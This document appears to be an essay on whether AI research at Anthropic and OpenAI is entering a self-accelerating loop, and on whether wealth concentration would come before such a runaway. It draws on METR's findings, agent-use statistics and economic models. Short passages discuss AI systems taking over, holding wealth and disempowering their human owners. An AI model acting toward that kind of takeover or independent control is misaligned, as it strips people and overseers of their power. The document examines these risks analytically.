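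Zvi, who puts the odds for 2027 lower, thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He says Paul Christiano, who used to represent the slow-takeoff view, now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause.

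Recent results give some reason to take forecasts of faster progress seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he reports that his own forecasts were also too cautious.

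This makes the Forecasting Research Institute's dates look somewhat late. We can't tell by how much, because underestimating the next year and a half of AI progress is different from being wrong about 2047. The evidence also doesn't show that company leaders would be good at predicting a runaway. Nobody has a track record of predicting one, and someone who extends a fast trend will do well for as long as the trend lasts.

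*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November 2026, argues that the trend itself is misleading. Forecasters rely heavily on tests in which a computer can tell whether the AI succeeded, but real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. But the article uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had released less detail. METR's estimate was about Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

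## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

A runaway would show up in the data as progress that keeps getting faster because of work that AI does. Faster progress that came only from buying more chips would not count.

On a chart where steady exponential progress is a straight line, runaway progress would appear as a line that keeps getting steeper. A single bend followed by a steeper straight line would indicate only a one-time increase in the pace.

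Outsiders can see how good each new AI model is, but not how much of the research behind it was done by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published some internal figures, and METR has spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data.

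### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, though leading still means working under human supervision. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, reads the index's graph as showing that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none with full autonomy.

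Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A Claude model might overrate Claude's part in a project, for instance because the work of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task on a computer over many steps) leaves a written record and a conversation between two researchers doesn't. If such a bias were constant, it would affect the February and August figures alike, so the rise between them is probably more reliable than either figure. But the index measures who leads the work, not what the work achieves. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the tasks, the laboratory might be only slightly faster than before.

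Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The second projection is much less secure than the first, because the share can't grow beyond 100 per cent and the last tasks people hand over are likely to be the hardest to automate.

OpenAI instead measures how long its AI agents run. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

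Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays means much less than three additional researchers for every person. Someone who keeps four agents running for six hours has used three agent-workdays, even if all four fail.

OpenAI cautions that although its researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, they also had far more computing power than before. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, and says the link between the amount of code its teams write and their research progress is uncertain.

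OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work. In January most of it was code. By August agents were doing more of every type of work, with a notable rise in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. This saves skilled people time, though more on fixing experiments than on developing ideas.

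Davidson suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI may number only in the "double digits". If he is right, thousands of extra hours of routine work might add little to progress until AI can do what those researchers do.

### From activity to research output

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to address this problem by asking about speed and value separately. Speed is the difference in how long a task takes with and without AI, and value is what the person's team or managers would find worthwhile. If an agent takes an hour to make a set of charts that would have taken a researcher two days, the speed gain is large. But if the researcher would never have spent two days on them, the agent hasn't saved two days of useful work. Speed figures can also understate the benefit when AI makes more valuable work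 possible.

Experiments should measure the speed-up better than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that its second study was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably some of the most active AI users. It attributed this mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, although it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The study's estimate is therefore probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and METR expected the problem to get worse as AI improved.

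Kirgis and colleagues tested research output more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

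Two cases are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the result fits OpenAI's figures. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents can evidently carry out much of a research project, but people still have to notice when it is going wrong. A company with good researchers to do this can gain a lot from agents that would fail by themselves, so the case studies don't measure how much faster such a company would be.

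### The pace in public data

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 37 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Data to September 2026 give about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is about 16 points a year. The rate of improvement therefore increased in 2024 and has been close to constant since, including during the months in which OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in hours worked.

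The acceleration probably had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had sped up, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI also found that several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well. If its preferred explanation is right, one of the clearest accelerations on record came from a new method that people developed.

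METR's time horizon shows a similar pattern for longer tasks. It is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
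| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Its January 2026 table gave a doubling every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, attributes the faster pace to the money that companies were moving into reinforcement learning, which is another cause of acceleration that doesn't involve AI doing research. It predicts that the pace will fall again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable part of their computing budgets.

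A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's first published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but 27 minutes at 80 per cent, and notes that there were few test tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. These faults cast doubt on the absolute horizon lengths, but less on the trend if they affect old and new models about equally.

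The measurement ceiling is a worse problem for detecting runaway progress. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the series passed that limit in spring 2026, just before the sharpest rise in OpenAI's use of agents. Longer tasks would fix this, but to know how long each one takes, METR would need to find skilled people to spend days or weeks on it.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

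In September 2026 Anthropic still reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace caused by AI. METR examined the company's records from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's report of 5 November, which moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts to 2027, gave a higher figure than Anthropic had published. METR reported a doubling in progress on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

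Most of the public case for a speed-up comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the result quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR allows for more error and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR says Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

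This result can differ from Epoch AI's straight line because the two indices measure different things. When Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring, outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's it amounted to about six months of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the high end. Coding and agent work probably matter more for AI research, so Anthropic's index may be the better one for this purpose, although outsiders can't inspect its tests.

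METR also saw models that the public hasn't. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes the newer models. Zvi says that with only the released models, one could still have argued that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A few points at the end of a line can change its slope a lot, so the next few models will be an important check.

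METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the present acceleration, a figure quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI adds 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is closer to Anthropic's September statement than the headline figure is.

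The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the 1.9. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's index supports this, since Claude was leading less than 1 per cent of the research as late as February 2026. Claude could already have been speeding people up as an assistant, and staff told METR that assistance is still the main way AI helps. But the public figures don't show whether the pace rose further as Claude's share of the work grew from 1 to 26 per cent. The report gives one slope for the whole year, and a runaway would require the slope to increase during that year.

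In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same amount. The 12 and the 1.7 could both be true. If people did 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the work as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast.

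In an earlier review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged the survey of staff too small and too coarse, and said the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. According to METR's later findings, something like this has now happened.

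Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers must still trust much of the report without seeing the evidence. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they do give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and fast progress appeals to investors.

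KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

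METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because the index covers tasks that a computer can easily check, and AI may be improving less at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 30 per cent above the one METR used for comparison, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. However, automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, data or computing power over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its present view.

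### How strong the loop is

AI can contribute a lot to AI research without setting off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement. In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going, "let alone run away".

In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, a loop that just sustains itself has a k of 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose people make 10 units of progress. With a k of 0.2, those units lead to 2 more through AI's help, those 2 lead to another 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. With a k of 0.1, the total is 11.1. AI would be speeding up research, but progress would still depend almost entirely on human work and funding.

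Naam starts from OpenAI's records of the tasks that researchers gave to agents between January and July. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. He estimates that they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 per cent success. Benchmarks give much longer task lengths at the same success rate. METR's figure for Mythos Preview was three hours, and Naam extrapolates from the Epoch index to about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra. Real research at OpenAI therefore looks 16 to 44 times harder than the benchmarks imply, though Naam warns that the benchmark tasks differ from the research tasks.

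He then argues that a self-sustaining loop would need AI to complete many such tasks in sequence, over weeks or months. As a rough illustration, if an eight-hour project consisted of 32 steps of 15 minutes, and an agent succeeded at each step independently 86 per cent of the time, it would complete all 32 without help less than 1 per cent of the time. This estimate is too low, because agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes.

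He also argued that each further gain in capability should increase research speed by less than the one before, and that faster progress should need exponentially more computing power and money. He saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

That last premise now looks like the weakest. METR's report came out less than two months later, and its data from unreleased models were not available to Naam. His use of the OpenAI figures has a related problem, because they count only work that agents finish without help, whereas the speed-up at Anthropic comes mostly from people and AI working together. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work fails Naam's test but may still save its user most of the day. The OpenAI figures are good evidence that AI can't yet run the research by itself, but weaker evidence of how much it speeds up human researchers.

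METR's numbers imply a stronger loop. In a chain like the one above, AI's share of all progress equals k. If AI's help contributes 0.72 to a pace of 1.9, its share is 38 per cent, which would make k about 0.4. The loop would then have to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself, rather than 5 to 10 times. This comparison is crude. Companies also got more AI labour by buying more chips. The part of AI's contribution that came from those purchases isn't feedback from AI progress, so the true k could be lower. But k could also be higher for the next improvement than for the average one, if each new model takes over more valuable work.

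Cunningham and colleagues, also in September 2026, agreed with Naam that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but found that it was getting stronger. Naam doubts that AI progress will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, but if the loop keeps strengthening, it might become self-sustaining without one.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are closer to Naam's view. According to Noahpinion's summary, they found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

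The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the change to be sudden. He points out that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, where great persistence turns up many results that people have missed. The comparison is weakest for new training methods that researchers can judge only after a large, expensive run.

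The next year of data should help to distinguish between these views. If Claude comes to lead most of Anthropic's research but the pace stays at about twice the old rate, the acceleration of 2026 would look like a one-off gain from good tools. If the pace rises to three or four times the old rate without a matching rise in computing power, Naam's estimate would be hard to defend.

Deliberate slowdowns will make such figures harder to interpret. OpenAI restricted its training systems after a security incident in July 2026 and tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. A chart of Astra's progress alone would have shown a sharp slowdown even though total training had hardly changed.

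## Whether a runaway could come before wealth and power concentrate

Automation can affect anyone who has a job or savings, whereas the AI research that might become self-accelerating employs only a few thousand people. Either a runaway or the concentration of wealth could come first. Ordinary automation could move income from workers to owners over years or decades, making economic concentration a serious problem while AI still depends on people to improve it. Or AI could start to drive its own progress while the economy looks much as it does now, before the slower shift of income has gone far.

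Few writers argue about the order directly, but their models and warnings imply one. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, gives the clearest model in which wealth concentrates first: the owners' share of income climbs for decades before growth takes off. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which Scott Alexander discussed in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (January 2025), also predicts that inequality will rise sharply just before the singularity, for instance because shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else.

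The warning from Chan and colleagues fits better with the runaway coming first. They think an intelligence explosion could bring large-scale labour disruption, along with other dangers, much faster than society can adapt. In that case, the runaway would cause most of the disruption.

### How owners come to receive more of the income

All income from production goes either to workers, as wages, or to the owners of capital, which is everything productive besides labour, from scissors to data centres. Whether the owners' share rises as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace people. If it is above 1, extra machines remain useful enough without extra workers that the owners' share rises. If it is below 1, there are soon too few people to operate the extra machines, and the income from each machine drops so much that the owners'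 share falls.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) illustrates the second case with a few people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs another oasis gets richer. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the supply has grown, and together they earn less than before.

In the standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes in proportion to (capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity. Suppose that capital starts with 40 per cent of income, which makes the ratio 40 to 60, or 0.67. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is one-third. Eight times as much capital per worker then doubles the ratio to 1.33, which gives capital 57 per cent. The table also shows what happens with other elasticities. ("Capital" here allows for quality, so a machine that does twice as much counts as two.)

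| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ is 0.8 | Capital share if σ is 1 | Capital share if σ is 1.5 | Average wage if σ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 1 |
| 8 | 28 per cent | 40 per cent | 57 per cent | 2 |
| 1,000 | 11 per cent | 40 per cent | 87 per cent | 21 |

Workers in the last row receive only 13 per cent of all income, but their average wage is 21 times as high as at the start. Concentration of this kind can still ruin particular workers, even though it doesn't make the average worker poorer. Nordhaus recalls the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and commanded high pay until mechanical calculators appeared. If a machine can do everything a worker does, the worker's wage falls with the price of the machine.

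The shift is slow unless capital improves very fast. An eightfold rise in capital per worker takes 70 years at 3 per cent annual growth and 22 years at 10 per cent.

Most evidence also puts today's elasticity near or below 1. Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish it from 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found quite consistently that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. The column for 1.5 therefore describes an economy in which machines replace people much more easily than they do now.

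If machines can't replace most workers until AI comes close to human ability, wealth and power can't shift far toward owners before AI could also do AI research. Concentration could come well before a runaway only if AI became good at ordinary work long before it became good at research, or if companies automated research slowly for some other reason.

A high capital share makes incomes unequal only if few people own the capital, which is already the case. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. If all capital income were split in the same way, the richest tenth's capital income would be 37 per cent of national income when the capital share is 40 per cent, 53 per cent when it is 57, and 81 per cent when it is 87. These figures are somewhat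 too high, since people own housing more evenly than shares. Still, wealth is already concentrated, so a runaway could only come before it becomes much more so.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus wanted to know whether falling computing costs were about to transform the economy. In his main simulation, the number of workers stays the same, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Economic growth rises slowly for decades and goes off the top of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 per cent a year, even though almost all income goes to capital.

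Nordhaus counted growth above 20 per cent a year as the Singularity. In the simulation, growth passes that rate at about the time the capital share passes 80 per cent. The two are linked because machines can produce more machines faster than people can produce more workers. Once machines supply nearly all the inputs, capital is in effect making more capital, and each improvement in the machines raises the growth rate. A rising capital share is therefore both a measure of economic concentration and one of his signs that a singularity is approaching.

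He tested for six such signs in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 |
| The capital share is rising | Yes, but on trend it reaches 80 per cent only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No: the overall ratio had been slowly falling |
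| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes, but they would take more than a century to dominate |
| Official figures are hiding rapid productivity growth | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity "is not near". The date of 2100, give or take 20 years, assumes that capital's share of income keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. He called this kind of projection primitive and admitted that nobody fully understood why the share was rising. Some economists attributed much of the rise to housing or to faulty measurement. If they are right, the trend is weak evidence that machines are replacing workers.

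In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, one participant took the results as evidence against an early singularity but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. They also objected that the tests rely on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change will look like. Those assumptions matter more than the data for the order of events. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant, with capital improving by 10 per cent in both year 1 and year 70. All the acceleration comes from machines gradually taking over production, so wealth and power have to concentrate before growth runs away.

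In an intelligence explosion, the rate of innovation itself would rise. Nordhaus's model assumes that it doesn't, so the model can't rule out an intelligence explosion while capital still receives 40 per cent of income.

### A runaway that the tests would miss

If AI improved only its own software, the first stages would happen inside a few companies, on chips they already had. Suppose AI replaced 10,000 researchers who each earned $1 million a year, and all their pay went to the companies' owners instead. That would move $10 billion a year from labour to capital, about 0.03 per cent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. The trend Nordhaus measured moves more than that in a month.

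His other tests would probably miss it too. National productivity figures wouldn't change much until other businesses used the new systems. The stock of computers would look the same, because in a software runaway the same computers do more. Official statistics also arrive late, and a sensible analyst averages them over a year or so to remove noise, but the tenfold speed-up in software progress that Chan and colleagues calculated takes only 17 months.

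Nordhaus expected that a shift of nearly all income to capital would "flash warning signals" in time for people to think about how to organise such a society. This is a reasonable hope if the runaway spreads through the whole economy. The same goes for one that needs many more chips, factories and power stations, because the investment would be hard to hide. But if software alone is enough for a runaway, the warning would have to come from inside the AI companies, for example from the measurements METR made at Anthropic.

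A steady rise in capital's share of income could also lead people to mistakenly expect a singularity when the actual cause was expensive housing or weaker unions.

### What the economic data show so far

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is a monthly version of Nordhaus's exercise. It tracks 12 indicators for the United States, including three of his signs, and compares recent data with expectations based on the years before 2020. On 1 July 2026 it rated the evidence for a transformation as strong on two indicators, mild on four and neutral on six, and found nothing decisive overall.

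The two strong indicators were the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets. Interest rates, electricity generation and two other measures of computing's importance counted as mild evidence. Economic output and productivity were growing at about their usual pace.

"Strong" means less here than it seems to, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so an old trend that continues counts as evidence. The capital share was already rising before today's AI existed, and the tracker shows only that it has kept rising. Trammell and Patel put it at up to 44 per cent in American non-farm businesses, above the 20 to 40 per cent that has been normal in rich countries.

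The tracker also measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up with owners of capital, counting the shares paid out by every supplier along the way. If machines could build machines without people, that share would be 100 per cent. It is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet of an industry that can reproduce itself without workers.

Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as the singularity approached, so he counted the slow fall in the ratio of capital to output as evidence against a singularity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped this test because the ratio would eventually fall if each machine produced ever more. The slow fall is therefore ambiguous evidence.

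Some economists think AI is already raising productivity. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics noted that the output of American information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution (Fortune, 2026). Those industries use AI more than most. They had also hired too many people during the pandemic, which explains some of the earlier job cuts. His evidence is consistent with the neutral rating for the whole economy, because a gain in a few industries may barely show in the total.

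Workplace use of AI in 2025 also suggests that its national effect was still limited. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports estimates that the share of people using it rose from about 30 per cent at the end of 2024 to 36 per cent a year later, but only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day. In mid-2025 workers used generative AI during 5.7 per cent of all working hours, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. That would have saved about 5 per cent of working time if it made them twice as fast during those hours, or about 1.4 per cent if it made them a quarter faster. But the figure for hours is more than a year old and predates the best agents.

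Spending on AI has grown much faster than its use. The five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. That was about 19 times OpenAI's annual revenue at the time. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* gives the paper's projections as $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19 per cent of all private fixed investment in the United States.

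Wachter and Wachter tried to infer what these companies must expect, given that they risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match their spending. In their model, the investment makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. They then add two years, each with a 50 per cent chance of another boom. Windfall Trust reports that average economic growth in the model rises from 2 per cent a year to 7. That would be extraordinary, but it is about a third of the rate that Nordhaus counted as a singularity. The model shows only what would justify the spending. Investors in earlier booms have been wrong, and John Quiggin thinks today's are slightly more likely than not to be wrong too.

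AI research appears to be changing faster than the distribution of income. At 0.47 points a year, the capital share would need about 28 years to rise from 44 to 57 per cent, and more than 75 to reach 80. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Even if that researcher arrived ten years later than forecast, the capital share would have risen by only about 5 points on its present trend. AI able to do AI research would speed up that trend, but only after it arrived. Such AI might also be too weak to start a runaway, in which case the slow shift of income would continue and wealth and power would concentrate first.

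A runaway needs large numbers of advanced chips, and a handful of companies are buying most of them. Income might still be divided much as it is today when a runaway began, but those companies would already control the computing power and the decision to start one.

### Whether inequality would become permanent

The No Set Gauge essay argues that people who are rich when AI takes over all work will stay rich. Nobody will be able to rise by working or by founding a company, because AI will do both better. Everyone will have about equally good investment advice from AI, so they will earn about the same return. A family that starts with a thousand times as much as another will still be a thousand times richer after both fortunes grow a millionfold. Governments will also have less reason to keep citizens educated and content, since national power will no longer depend on their work.

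Trammell and Patel think the gap would keep widening, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because only large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent. If one family earns 20 per cent a year, another earns 15, and both reinvest everything, the ratio between their fortunes grows more than eightfold in 50 years. In the past, accumulation by the rich limited the gap by pushing down returns and pushing up wages, but it would no longer do so under full automation.

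They expect the same problem between countries. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones in recent decades because they could import equipment and make better use of their workers. If labour no longer matters, this way of catching up disappears.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a response to Trammell and Patel's essay, objects that they should have worked out from the supply of and demand for capital whether workers' share of income could plausibly fall to zero, rather than assuming it. Trammell and Patel do make their whole argument conditional on full automation, by which they mean that machines can make a close substitute for every product and that capital is abundant. They give no date for it. If people insist on human nurses, teachers or musicians and spend more on them as everything else gets cheaper, labour could keep a sizeable share of income for as long as machines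 offered no good substitute.

Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that the future will be one of permanent, fixed inequality:

- AI might kill everyone, a possibility he finds more serious than inequality.
- Well-meaning superintelligences might abolish differences in wealth. He doubts this, because companies and governments will want AI to obey them.
- Governments might tax the rich until everyone is equal.
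- Rich people might divide their fortunes among very many children, though he expects others not to.
- Space might offer so much room that rich and poor would seldom meet. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy.
- The largest gaps might be between generations and not between today's rich and poor.
- There might be little left to buy except prestige goods.
- People might move to virtual worlds in which anyone could be rich.

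The third reply is the strongest answer to the argument, and Alexander considers it pretty likely. Voters who reject wealth taxes today, when private investment drives growth, might support taxing immortal plutocrats who no longer contribute anything. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They favour a steep tax on capital, especially on large inheritances.

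Trammell and Patel also explain why such a tax might fail. Owners can move new investment to a country with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and owners reinvest all the earnings abroad, the low-tax country has twice as much capital after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year. A country that attracted enough investment could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and ignore any sanctions. They conclude that the tax would have to be global.

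Alexander's sixth reply gives a deliberately extreme example in which investments grow a thousandfold in the first year after the singularity and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million at the end of the year, while a neighbour who spends it all has no savings. This undermines the claim that today's wealth ranking would stay fixed, since people who start with nothing can overtake others by saving. But it supports the broader worry that small early differences would become enormous.

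In several of his other replies, he doesn't dispute that inequality would last, but gives reasons why it might matter less. People who never meet a trillionaire may not mind that trillionaires exist, but if wealth brings political power, they will still live under the rules trillionaires make.

### Whether the owners would keep control

All of this assumes that human owners stay in charge. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He compares human owners in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and people who understood them grew rich faster than people who owned farmland.

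Human investors might try to avoid this by buying a small share of everything. Millidge replies that new companies often create most of the growth in such a period, and that outsiders struggle to buy into all of them. Some of the gains would go to the AI systems running the new businesses. If each round of growth moved 1 per cent of humans' remaining ownership to these systems, humans would own less than half after 69 rounds, or after seven rounds if it moved 10 per cent.

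People could still become enormously richer while their share of total wealth shrank towards zero. Wealth would also pass to AI systems only if they could keep what they earn. If the law allowed only people and human-owned companies to hold property, and somebody could enforce it, the gains would go to human newcomers, as they did in the nineteenth century. Millidge recommends preventing AI systems from supporting themselves independently. Trammell and Patel's forecast of dynasties that own everything therefore depends on both secure property rights and owners who can control managers far more capable than they are.

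The same difficulty affects democracy. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some political power after their work lost its value, because the ability to cause destruction also gives people power. A reader commented on their essay that the weapons they mean, such as engineered viruses, mostly threaten humans. A state that ran largely on machines would have less to fear from them and a strong reason to restrict the people who might use them.

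Chan and colleagues warn of a faster route to concentrated power, in which an intelligence explosion turns a modest lead in AI into a decisive one. They say this could severely weaken checks and balances within and between states, companies and branches of government, and that even the expectation of such a lead could provoke an international conflict.

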